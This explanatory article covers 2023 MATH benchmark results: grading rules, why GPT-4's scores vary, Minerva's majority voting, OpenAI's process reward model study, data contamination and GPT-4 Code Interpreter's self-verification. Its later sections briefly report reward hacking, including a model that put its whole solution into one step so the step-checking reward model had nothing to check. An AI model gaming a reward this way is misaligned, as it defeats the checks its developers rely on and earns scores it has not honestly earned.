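# MATH benchmark scores in 2023: GPT-4, process supervision and verification methods

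## How MATH is scored, and what GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra reached by prompting alone

MATH is a dataset of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. Researchers use it to measure how well language models solve problems that take more than routine calculation. A model's score is the percentage of test problems for which its final answer is correct. Reported scores for versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, range from about 25% to 84%.

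GPT-4 and its closest rival, Google's Gemini Ultra, scored below 55% on MATH with prompting alone. The highest scores required additional methods. OpenAI reached 78.2% on a subset of 500 problems by using a trained scoring model to choose among many answers. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reached 84.3% by having GPT-4 run code and taking a vote over 16 answers.

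### The problems and the grading

The problems in MATH come from contests such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*). The dataset has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, covering seven subjects (prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus) and five levels of difficulty. The first questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, and AIME questions are level 5.

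In one sample MATH problem, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the task is to count the different pairs he can pick. There is one pair of yellows and six pairs of different colours, so the answer is 7. Each problem comes with a written solution that ends in a boxed answer. A grading program compares the boxed answer in the model's output with this reference answer and gives no partial credit. It ignores harmless differences such as 0.5 for 1/2, a missing unit or factors in another order.

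The program also doesn't check the reasoning, so a model can get credit for a correct answer despite a bad argument. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) estimated how often this happens with Minerva, a Google model built for mathematics. They read a mid-sized Minerva's solutions to 100 test problems. Among solutions with the right final answer, they estimated that about 8% overall and 30% at level 5 had faulty or incomplete reasoning. A MATH score therefore somewhat overstates how many problems a model solves with sound reasoning, especially among the hard ones.

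To measure human performance, Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students one hour to solve 20 random test problems without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors. The best language model of the time scored 6.9%. Extrapolating from existing models, Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. They called that impractical, but GPT-4 passed 40% two years later.

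### What a tester has to decide

Two people can test the same model on MATH and get very different scores because the dataset doesn't specify every test condition. They may use all 5,000 test problems or only some of them, and they may let the model run code or limit it to text. The model's developer may also have trained it on MATH's training problems.

Testers also choose the prompt. Most use a few-shot prompt, which shows the model some solved examples before the question. Lewkowycz and colleagues used four examples ("4-shot"), while *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad test suite, uses eight by default. The examples may show only final answers, or they may include a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning written before the answer. Writing out the reasoning can raise or lower scores. Hendrycks and colleagues found that their 2021 models did worse when they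 wrote out a solution first, but every prompt-only result below for which the testers describe the prompt uses written reasoning.

Grading methods also differ. Lewkowycz and colleagues compared answers with SymPy, an algebra library that recognises 1/√3 and √3/3 as the same number. Comparing the answers as strings would mark one form wrong if the reference answer used the other.

The last choice is how many answers to draw for each problem, and Minerva is the clearest case of what that can do.

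### Minerva in 2022

Google built Minerva by further training PaLM, an existing language model, on web pages with mathematical content and on scientific papers. The largest version, with 540 billion parameters, scored 33.6% on MATH, compared with 8.8% for PaLM at the same size. Both scores are based on one answer per problem.

Lewkowycz and colleagues then applied majority voting, also called self-consistency. They had Minerva write 64 solutions to each problem, with some randomness so that the solutions differed, and submitted the most common final answer. The score rose to 50.3%. Voting works because a problem usually has many wrong answers and only one right one. If 20 of 64 attempts at the marble problem end in 7 and the other 44 are spread over 6, 9, 10, 15 and so on, 7 wins even though fewer than a third of the attempts were right. Voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than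 the right one.

Majority voting soon stops improving as samples are added. On MATH, 64 samples gave 97% of the accuracy that Lewkowycz and colleagues got from much larger numbers. The score keeps rising with more samples if the model gets credit when any of them is right. By that count, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva reached 84.5% with 256 samples per problem, against 43.4% by majority vote and 27.6% with a single answer. But the 84.5% doesn't measure what a user would get, because picking out the right sample requires knowing the answer. Some samples also reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Allowing for these, Lewkowycz and colleagues put the figure only at above 68%.

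### Why GPT-4 has several scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results for seven academic benchmarks, including 92.0% on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school word problems. MATH is not one of them, so GPT-4's MATH score had to come from outside researchers.

The lowest commonly quoted figure for GPT-4, about 42%, has no clear source. *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists 42.5% and credits OpenAI's report, but the benchmark tables in that report contain no such score. Zhou and colleagues list 42.2% and name no source. The figure probably comes from "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a study of GPT-4 by Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft. According to the survey *GPTEval* (2023), Bubeck and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Minerva and found GPT-4 well ahead. People have repeated the number without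 the prompt that produced it, which makes it a poor baseline for measuring improvement.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-4 themselves, using a prompt with deliberately long and complex worked examples. With one answer per problem, it scored 50.36% overall. Scores varied widely by subject, from 71.6% in prealgebra to 23.4% in intermediate algebra.

GPT-4's starting score of 50.36% happens to be almost the same as Minerva's 50.3% with 64 votes, so the two are easy to confuse. The abstract of the progressive-hint paper reports a rise on MATH from 50.3% to 53.9%, using Minerva's score, the previous record, as the baseline.

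The 53.9% comes from progressive-hint prompting, which feeds the model its own earlier answers. The loop runs as follows:

1. Ask the question with the ordinary prompt and note the answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that the answer is near to the one just given.
3. If the new answer equals the previous one, stop and submit it. Otherwise add it to the hint and ask again.

If the model first answers 6 to the marble problem, the second prompt includes 6 as a hint. If the model then answers 7, the third prompt includes both 6 and 7 as hints. If it answers 7 again, the loop ends. The process never uses the answer key. Because the model might simply copy the hint, the prompt includes some worked examples with a correct hint and some with a wrong one, all leading to the right answer. In tests with an older OpenAI model on six other datasets, this mixture did slightly better on average than correct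 hints alone when the worked examples were complex, but made no difference when they were simpler.

The loop raised GPT-4's MATH score by 3.5 points, or 177 problems, with gains in all seven subjects. It took an average of 2.85 model calls per problem (the minimum is two, since the loop needs two matching answers). That is far fewer calls than 64 votes require, but the result is still not quite a single-answer score.

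Google tested GPT-4 through OpenAI's API in November 2023 for comparison with its own new model. *Gemini* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 52.9% on MATH with a 4-shot prompt.

Scores can differ widely even when tests use the same number of worked examples. *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from ByteDance and the University of Illinois, used one 4-shot prompt with written reasoning to test three dated versions of GPT-4. The March 2023 version scored 38.6%, the June version 35.7% and the November version 25.3%, which is less than half of Google's 4-shot result.

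GPT-4's MATH score fell by a third between March and November, but its mathematical ability is unlikely to have fallen that much. The November version scored 89.8% on GSM-8K, close to March's 92.1%, and its score on a programming test rose from 66.3% to 84.6%. A likelier explanation for at least part of the drop is that the newer version formatted its answers in a way the grading program failed to read. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues deliberately count such failures as errors because they regard following the requested format as part of a model's ability. That rule is defensible, but it means their scores measure both mathematical ability and compliance with formatting instructions.

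### Gemini Ultra and the size of a lead

Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 with a 4-shot MATH score of 53.2%. It had measured GPT-4 at 52.9%, a difference of 15 problems out of 5,000.

Sampling error alone could explain a 15-problem lead. Suppose the test is a random draw of n problems from a large stock of similar ones, and a model can solve a share p of that stock. Its score will typically miss p by about one standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.53 and n = 5,000, that is √(0.2491/5,000), or about 0.7 points. The lead is 0.3 points, less than half the standard error of either score.

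Both models were tested on the same problems, so only those that one solved and the other missed affect the comparison. Google did not publish how many there were. If there were 1,000, the standard error of the difference would be √1,000/5,000, or about 0.6 points. That is still twice the lead, so on this evidence the two models were level.

Google also tested both models on 150 AMC problems from 2022 and 2023. Gemini Ultra solved 48 (32%) and GPT-4 solved 45 (30%). With so few problems, the standard error of each score is close to 4 percentage points, so this result does not show which model is better either.

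The standard error covers only the luck of which problems are in the test. It leaves out the tester's own choices, and for GPT-4 those moved the score far more:

| Model | MATH score | Prompt | Answers per problem | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 540B | 33.6% | 4-shot | 1 | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| Minerva 540B | 50.3% | 4-shot | 64, majority vote | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 42.2% or 42.5% | not given where quoted | not given where quoted | probably Microsoft |
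| GPT-4, March, June and November versions | 38.6%, 35.7%, 25.3% | 4-shot | 1 | Zheng, Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 50.4% | long worked examples | 1 | Zheng, Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 53.9% | the same, plus hints | 2.85 calls on average | Zheng, Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 52.9% | 4-shot | 1 | Google |
| Gemini Ultra | 53.2% | 4-shot | 1 | Google |

The last two rows are the only close comparison here between two companies' models with the same tester and the same number of worked examples, and their scores are tied.

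### MATH problems in the training data

OpenAI states in an appendix to its GPT-4 report that it mixed problems from the MATH and GSM-8K training sets into GPT-4's training data to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. It held some of the problems back, and the rest made up a tiny fraction of the training data.

Training on MATH's 7,500 training problems is not contamination, because those problems exist for models to learn from and the 5,000 test problems remain new. Contamination means that test problems, or close copies of them, are in the training data, so a model may simply recall the answers. Using the training problems does change what the score measures, because GPT-4 had already trained on questions of the same style as the test. OpenAI advised readers to treat the GSM-8K result as "something in-between true few-shot transfer and full benchmark-specific tuning", and the same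 advice fits every GPT-4 score on MATH.

It is unclear how much the practice helped GPT-4, since OpenAI's report has no comparison with a version trained without it. Evidence from other models is mixed. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that further training on MATH did not improve Minerva's score but did help PaLM, which had seen less mathematics. Google gave Gemini Ultra a hundred extra training steps on web text matching the training set of HellaSwag, a commonsense test, and its HellaSwag score reached 96.0%. The published score without those steps, from a somewhat different prompt, was 87.8%.

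It is not known whether GPT-4 was trained on MATH test problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues noted that MATH problems circulate on the web, but OpenAI reported no search for them in GPT-4's training data. It did search for GSM-8K test problems and found about 1% of them. For that search, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from each test problem, took three random 50-character strings, and checked whether any of them appeared in the training text. OpenAI acknowledged that this method can miss slightly altered copies.

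Google used newer AMC problems to guard against leaks, and GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra tied on them as they had on MATH, so leaked problems probably do not explain the tie. Leaks may still have raised both models' MATH scores, but the drop from 53% on MATH to about 30% on the AMC set does not show by how much, because the AMC problems are harder.

A more direct test is to alter the problems and see whether the score falls, as it should if a model has memorised answers. In 2022, Lewkowycz and colleagues reworded or changed the numbers in 20 MATH problems that the 62-billion-parameter Minerva had solved by majority vote. Its accuracy was not clearly higher on the originals than on the altered versions. They also searched the mathematical web pages in Minerva's training data for the 100 correctly solved problems with the strongest majorities and found none. Twenty problems are too few to detect a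 small effect, and the result does not carry over to GPT-4, whose training data included MATH's training problems. OpenAI did not report checking that data for the test problems.

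## Choosing among many answers with a process reward model

OpenAI published its 78.2% result in May 2023. For each of the 500 problems, a system built on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions, and a second model picked the one to submit. This procedure is called best-of-N, here with N = 1,860.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two ways to train the model that picks the answer. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from whether each whole solution reached the right answer, while a process reward model (PRM) learns from whether each step is correct. The 78.2% score came from a PRM.

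### Building the system

OpenAI started with pretrained GPT-4, which had been trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), without human feedback. OpenAI then trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, including problems with solutions and discussions of mathematics. Google had used 38.5 billion less strictly filtered tokens for Minerva.

Lightman and colleagues turned this model into the generator, which writes the solutions. They had the model solve MATH training problems, kept the solutions with correct final answers, and trained it on those for a single pass. They did this only so that it would write one step per line. They did not use the reward models to train the generator, so the PRM contributed to the 78.2% only by choosing among finished solutions.

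People then read the generator's solutions line by line and labelled each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for doubtful cases, such as a valid step that was a poor idea. The labellers could see the correct final answer but no reference solution. OpenAI published the resulting dataset, PRM800K, which has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first wrong step, partly to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple. If a solution is correct, both kinds of label show that every step is right. If it is incorrect, an outcome label shows that there is a mistake somewhere, and step labels also show where the first one is.

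They also chose which solutions to label. A PRM learns little from obvious errors, so they looked for solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in the wrong answer. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. The team repeated the selection over ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. This phase produced about 95% of the labels. Only 13% of the solutions in it reached the correct answer, although 74% of the labelled steps were correct.

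### Turning step scores into one score

After each step of a solution, the PRM outputs a probability that the step is correct. To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities and treated the product as the probability that every step is correct.

Multiplying the step probabilities penalizes long solutions. Suppose one solution has 20 steps, each with a probability of 0.98, and another has 5 steps at 0.95. The products are 0.98^20 = 0.67 and 0.95^5 = 0.77, so the short solution ranks higher even though the PRM gives each step of the long one a higher probability. Scoring each solution by its lowest step probability ranks the long one higher, 0.98 to 0.95.

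The scoring rule made little difference. Lightman and colleagues tried both the product and the minimum of the step scores, and counted neutral steps as either positive or negative. The four combinations scored between 77.4% and 78.2%, a difference of four problems out of 500. The published figure is the highest of the four, so picking the best rule can have added at most 0.8 points.

### Results on the 500 problems

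Lightman and colleagues compared the PRM with an ORM and with majority voting, all choosing from the same 1,860 solutions per problem. They also ran a smaller test on recent exam questions, with 100 solutions per question:

| Selection method | 500 MATH problems | Recent AP and AMC questions |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| ORM | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority voting | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The standard error of the PRM's score is about 1.8 points on 500 problems, compared with 0.6 for the same score on all 5,000. The PRM solved 29 more problems than the ORM, a lead of 5.8 points. If exactly one of the two was right on 100 problems, the standard error of the difference would be √100/500, or 2 points. The lead is almost three times that, so luck is an unlikely explanation. On the same assumption, the ORM's lead of 14 problems over majority voting is only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily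 be chance.

The PRM's advantage also grew with the number of solutions. When Lightman and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them, the PRM beat the ORM in every group. In the easiest group, the ORM's score fell slightly as the number of solutions rose, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM rates highly.

A PRM can pick out a correct answer that is too rare to win a vote. When asked to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, the generator succeeded in about 0.1% of attempts, or roughly two out of 1,860, and the PRM ranked a correct solution first. Lightman and colleagues hand-picked this example, but they also published failures. In one, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag into Bob's, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the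 probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The generator counted five ways for Bob to return the right colour, but there are ten, because he then holds two balls of that colour. The PRM missed the error and accepted 1/6 instead of the correct answer, 1/3.

### A fairer comparison of the two reward models

The 5.8-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The PRM was trained on PRM800K, which contains many convincing wrong answers, while the ORM was trained on 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, about ten times as much data. Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would have been a poor test because few of its solutions are correct, and adding those solutions to the ORM's random sample did not help.

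The ORM's labels also had a flaw: they came from final answers alone, so lucky answers counted as correct.

To deal with both problems, Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment with small models, which had used about 200 times less computing power in pretraining. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large PRM did the labelling. They drew between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and trained three series of reward models on identical solutions with different labels:

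- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first error;
- one label per solution from the large PRM, "correct" only if it accepted every step;
- one label per solution from checking the final answer.

Step labels gave the best results in best-of-500 selection at every amount of training data. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM came second, ahead of final-answer checking. The gap between step labels and whole-solution labels is the paper's clearest evidence for step labels, because it remains when solutions that reach the right answer by luck no longer count as correct. A weakness of this evidence is that a model replaced the human labellers.

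Using the small models, Lightman and colleagues also estimated that labels were 2.6 times as efficient when the selection favoured convincing wrong answers as when answers were chosen at random. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a December 2023 analysis, estimated that switching from outcome to process supervision improved performance about as much as an eightfold increase in training compute.

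### Where MATH-500 came from

PRM800K covers 12,000 MATH problems, made up of the 7,500 training problems and 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems. Lightman and colleagues added the test problems because they had begun to label several solutions to the same training problems and feared that the PRM would overfit to them. They kept the other 500 test problems, chosen at random, for evaluation. This subset became known as MATH-500, and its mix of subjects and difficulty levels resembles that of the full test set.

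The 78.2% is therefore a fair estimate of how the system would do on similar unseen problems, though using only 500 problems widens the margin of error. Nobody could check the figure on the original 5,000 problems, because the PRM had trained on 90% of them. The same restriction applies to any later model that trains on PRM800K. A forecasting contest on MATH scores later rejected the figure.

Lightman and colleagues thought it likely that some MATH test problems were in GPT-4's pretraining data. They had searched the 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text for matches with the test set, but such a search misses rephrased problems. They saw no clear signs of memorisation in the solutions they read. They also argued that any leak would help all three selection methods about equally, which supports the comparison between the methods more than the 78.2% score itself.

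The exam questions in the table give stronger evidence, because they appeared after OpenAI compiled the pretraining data. They come from AP exams in calculus, chemistry and physics (end-of-course tests for American high-school pupils) and from the AMC 10 and AMC 12. The paper's text gives the number of questions as 224, but the rows of its table add up to 234. The PRM again came first, in all four groups. The ORM did worse than majority voting in each of the three AP subjects and came second overall only because of the AMC problems, where it scored 49.1% against 32.8% for voting.

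### Why an earlier study found little difference

Six months earlier, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had made a similar comparison at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* and found almost no gap. They used GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, and used a reward model to weight 96 solutions per problem. The final answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with an ORM and 14.1% with a PRM.

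Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model learned something close to step checking. Its judgements after each step agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suggested that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally, and warned that this may not hold for other kinds of problems.

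They did find a large difference in reasoning errors when they trained the generator itself. One version learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate human solutions. With majority voting, the two had similar final-answer error rates (23.5% and 22.3%). But among solutions with a correct answer, 19.8% of the first version's had a reasoning error, compared with 11.4% of the second's.

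Lightman and colleagues replied that the two studies differ mainly in the amount of step labelling. Uesato and colleagues had 1,560 labelled solutions for their PRM, while PRM800K has 75,000. In the small-scale experiment, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, as Uesato and colleagues had found, but process supervision did better as the data grew. This explanation fits the evidence, but the studies also differ in the strength of the model and the difficulty of the problems, and no experiment separates the effects of these three differences.

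### The "negative alignment tax"

An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up to make an AI system safer. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision because it rewards reasoning that people have approved. A model that learns from outcomes alone may find ways to score well that nobody wanted. Since process supervision also gave higher scores, they concluded that its alignment tax is negative.

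OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), limits this claim to "at least in the math domain" and says it is unknown whether the result holds elsewhere. The experiment limits the claim further, since it showed only that a PRM trained on 800,000 human labels picks right answers more often. Lightman and colleagues trained only the reward models, so they did not show that process supervision makes a generator reason more safely. They also graded the chosen solutions by final answer and did not measure how many had sound reasoning.

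### Labels without human labellers

Because those labels were expensive, researchers looked for automatic ones. In December 2023, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed judging a step by whether it can lead to the correct answer. A model takes the solution up to that step and finishes it eight times. If any attempt reaches the known answer, the step counts as good.

The method needs only problems with known answers, but it mislabels some steps, because a model can reach the right answer after a wrong step or miss it after a correct one. On 160 steps from GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that the automatic labels matched their own 86% of the time with four attempts per step. More attempts lowered the agreement, because they gave wrong steps more chances to lead to a correct answer.

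On MATH-500, with 256 solutions per problem, Wang and colleagues' PRM beat an ORM by 1.7 to 4.1 points and majority voting by 1.6 to 5.1 points across three large generators. The smaller gaps are within the sampling error of a 500-problem test. The PRM's advantage over majority voting disappeared for a smaller generator, Mistral-7B, once they had improved it by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good output. Majority voting then scored 42.3% and the PRM 41.1%. They suspected that the PRM was now too weak to judge the improved generator.

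Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested such labels more thoroughly at Alibaba's Qwen team. They trained one PRM on 860,000 automatically labelled solutions and another on 264,000 samples from PRM800K, then tested both in two ways:

| PRM's training labels | Best-of-8, average of seven benchmarks | Finding the first wrong step (F1) |
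|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| No PRM, majority voting | 66.2% | – |

The F1 score combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error with accuracy on solutions that don't. The PRM trained on human labels did much better by this measure but was slightly worse at choosing answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-N gives full credit for a right answer even if the reasoning is faulty, so a PRM that correctly marks such a solution down can lose points for it. Several public PRMs behaved much like ORMs. In more than 40% of solutions, they gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the final answer.

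The team then kept only solutions for which the automatic labels and a second language model agreed on where the error was. Their largest PRM trained this way averaged 69.3% in best-of-8, against 68.9% for an ORM of the same size, but its F1 score for finding errors was 78.3, against the ORM's 38.9. On MATH, their best-of-8 scores were nearly equal, at 88.7% and 88.5%. These results don't directly contradict the 2023 gap, because each solution was chosen from 8 candidates instead of 1,860. The generator was also so strong that majority voting reached 87.1% on MATH, and perfect selection would have reached only 92.0%.

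### Why DeepSeek trained without reward models for reasoning

By early 2025, developers were getting higher scores by training the generator itself with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that learned mathematics this way, with a program using simple rules to check the final answer and the format. The model scored 97.3% on MATH-500 with one answer per problem. A version trained by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples first, scored 95.9%.

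DeepSeek used neither ORMs nor PRMs for reasoning tasks. It had found that during long training, models learn to exploit flaws in a reward model and score highly without reasoning better, which is called reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes computing power and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, adds that DeepSeek had tried PRMs early on and found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, or to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

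*Stop Summation* (2025) documents an example of this exploitation. Under one way of calculating step rewards, responses with more steps lost more points, and the model eventually put its entire solution into one step, leaving the PRM no separate steps to check. Adding a reward for verified final answers helped.

Reward hacking is less of a risk in best-of-N selection because the generator doesn't learn from the scores, but a search through 1,860 solutions can still find one that the PRM overrates. DeepSeek's experience is therefore a reason not to train a generator on PRM scores alone, but it doesn't invalidate the 2023 selection result.

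### Whether step labels are necessary

Theorists have asked whether outcome labels contain enough information to make step labels unnecessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that they often do. Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the known total for each recorded solution. A step that appears in many solutions, some good and some bad, gradually reveals its own value. With n recorded solutions of H steps each, the error in estimating how well a new strategy performs is at most proportional to

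H^1.5 × √(C × L / n).

Here C measures how much more often the new strategy takes particular steps than the recorded solutions do, and L grows slowly with the number of reward functions considered. If C and L stay the same, solutions twice as long need eight times as much data. This growth is substantial but much slower than exponential.

The guarantee depends on the recorded solutions covering the steps that matter. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that must gather their own data. It constructs a two-step task in which a learner with only outcome feedback needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d, the number of dimensions of the reward function. With feedback on each step, the number grows only with d². Both results concern reinforcement learning, so neither shows which reward model will choose better among finished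 MATH solutions.

Work in 2026 mostly combines step and outcome labels or replaces the human labeller. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses PRM800K, but with three outcome-labelled examples for each step-labelled one. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from outcome labels and updates the reward model as the generator changes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any PRM is a learned model and can be gamed, and proposes checking steps by program where possible.

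Step checking suits written proofs because they usually have no final answer to compare with a key. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a model to check proofs, using step labels grounded in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematics. It compares this model with one trained on PRM800K, and counts a proof as correctly labelled only if the model judges every step correctly.

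## Running code and checking the answer with it

The reward models described so far score a solution based on its text. A program can test the solution more directly because a computer does the arithmetic exactly. In July 2023, OpenAI gave all paying ChatGPT users access to Code Interpreter, a plug-in that lets GPT-4 write and run Python programs.

GPT-4 Code Interpreter writes some reasoning and a short program, OpenAI's system runs the program in an isolated environment, and the output or error message goes back into the conversation. The model then writes more reasoning, another program or the final answer. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by the scheduling-software company Clockwise, the session lasts as long as the conversation, so later programs can build on earlier ones.

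The model can also use the output to notice a mistake. In one MATH problem, a bus stops every 20 minutes starting at 5:13, and Jerry arrives at 8:35. How long does he wait? The model's first program returned −311 minutes, which it rejected because a wait can't be negative. Two revised versions returned 331, which it rejected because the buses are only 20 minutes apart. It started again with a simpler method and got the right answer, 18. Zhou and colleagues call this self-debugging.

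### How much code adds

To measure the effect of code, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 Code Interpreter the MATH problems with three prompts, none of which included worked examples. The first prompt forbade code, and the model scored 60.8%. The second allowed one program per problem, and the score rose to 67.6%. The third let the model use code freely, and it scored 69.7%. Allowing one program therefore added 6.8 points (6.9 in the August 2023 version of the paper), and unlimited use added another 2.1.

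The 60.8% is surprisingly high, about seven points above the 53.9% that GPT-4 reached with progressive hints, although the model used almost no code. Zhou and colleagues emphasise a rise of 27.5 points, from 42.2% for GPT-4 to 69.7% with Code Interpreter, but in their own test, code accounts for only 8.9 points of that rise.

One of their examples shows what code can and can't fix. Two positive integers have a greatest common divisor of 6 and a least common multiple of 126, and the task is to find their smallest possible sum. The product of the two numbers must be 6 × 126 = 756. The three prompts led to three different answers:

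- Without code, the model listed pairs of factors of 756 and chose 21 and 36, for a sum of 57.
- With one program, it found the pair with the smallest sum, 27 and 28, and answered 55.
- With free use of code, it computed the product, noted that both numbers must be multiples of 6, and searched again. It found 18 and 42 and gave the correct answer, 60.

The single program correctly found 27 and 28, the closest two factors that multiply to 756. But their greatest common divisor is 1, which violates a condition of the problem that the model had left out. The model got the problem right only when it added the condition in its reasoning between two programs.

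Zhou and colleagues also found that prompts that led to more code use gave higher scores at every difficulty level, especially the harder ones. They suggest that short programs mixed with reasoning work better than one long program, and that the model benefits from seeing its errors. Their experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

### Code-based self-verification

Self-debugging catches crashes and absurd results, but a wrong answer that looks reasonable can still get through. Zhou and colleagues therefore added an instruction to solve the problem with code and then "verify it using code interpreter by yourself". They call this code-based self-verification (CSV). The check has three possible results:

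- **True:** the model submits the answer.
- **False:** the model revises its solution and checks again.
- **Uncertain:** the model found no good way to check, and submits the answer anyway.

In one example, the model has to find the smallest positive integer x for which 100,000,000/x⁴ is less than 1. It computes the fourth root of 100,000,000, which is 100, and proposes that as the answer. The check substitutes 100 into the fraction and gets exactly 1, which is not less than 1, so it returns False. The model then tries 101, which passes.

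In half of the 50 solutions that Zhou and colleagues sampled, the model checked its answer by substituting it back into the problem, which was the most common check. In others, it solved the problem a second way, rechecked each part of the solution, or approximated the answer, for instance by adding up the first 10,000 terms of an infinite series.

CSV raised the score from 69.7% to 73.5%. Some of that gain may come from using more code, because the prompt also includes an instruction to use code in every sub-step. Still, checking seems to help only when the model does it with code. When Zhou and colleagues asked the model to verify its answers in words, it scored 69.3%, slightly below the 69.7% it scored without checking.

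When a model checks its answer in words, it can approve the method without redoing the calculation. In one case, the model had to add up 4n³ + 6n² + 4n + 1 for every n from 8 to 23. It got 302,064, said it couldn't check the sum by hand, judged that the method looked sound, and marked the answer True. A short program would have exposed the error by computing the correct sum, which is 24⁴ − 8⁴ = 327,680 because each term equals (n + 1)⁴ − n⁴.

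The gains from CSV varied by subject. Scores rose by 8.4 points in number theory and 6.7 in counting and probability, but by 0.6 in geometry, from 53.4% to 54.0%. Prealgebra rose by 0.2, though it was already at 86.3%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that geometry gained little because it often requires working with pictures as well as text, but they didn't test this explanation.

Checks sometimes fail too. In a sample of 100 problems, a sound check corrected a wrong solution in 7 cases, but the check failed to confirm a correct solution in 5. Both the solution and the check were wrong in another 12. The model may also disregard a sound check. In one attempt at a geometry problem, it calculated an angle of 60° when the answer was 120°. The check returned False, but the model treated the check as wrong and kept 60°.

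### Weighting the votes

Zhou and colleagues then had the model solve each problem 16 times and used the results of the checks to weight the votes. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of its votes:

score = w_T × (True votes) + w_U × (Uncertain votes) + w_F × (False votes)

The answer with the highest score wins. If all three weights are 1, this is ordinary majority voting.

Suppose the weights are 1 for True, 0.5 for Uncertain and 0.2 for False. Answer A has nine votes, two of them True and seven False, so it scores 2 + 1.4 = 3.4. Answer B has seven votes, five of them True and two Uncertain, so it scores 5 + 1 = 6 and wins even though A has the majority.

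The weighting makes sense because a True verdict is usually reliable. Averaged over five sets of solutions, 95.9% of the answers that the model marked True were correct. A False verdict is much less informative, because among correct answers marked either True or False, about one in five was marked False. That is a good reason to give False votes a small weight instead of discarding them.

The version of the paper published at the ICLR 2024 conference includes the scores needed to separate the effects of checking, voting and weighting:

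| Instruction to the model | Answers per problem | MATH score |
|---|---|---|
| Use no code | 1 | 60.8% |
| Use code once | 1 | 67.6% |
| Use code freely | 1 | 69.7% |
| Check the answer in words | 1 | 69.3% |
| Check the answer with code (CSV) | 1 | 73.5% |
| Use code freely | 16, majority vote | 79.9% |
| CSV | 16, majority vote | 83.5% |
| CSV | 16, weighted vote | 84.3% |

When both used CSV, weighted voting beat plain voting by only 0.8 points, or 39 problems out of 5,000. It did better at every number of samples tested, as long as True votes counted most and False votes counted no more than Uncertain ones. When False votes counted most, it did worse than plain voting. Zhou and colleagues compared these settings on MATH itself and mention no separate problems for choosing the weights, so the 0.8 points may slightly overstate the improvement.

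CSV adds 3.7 points with majority voting and 3.9 without it. The largest gain comes from plain majority voting, which adds about 10 points with or without CSV.

### The headline comparison

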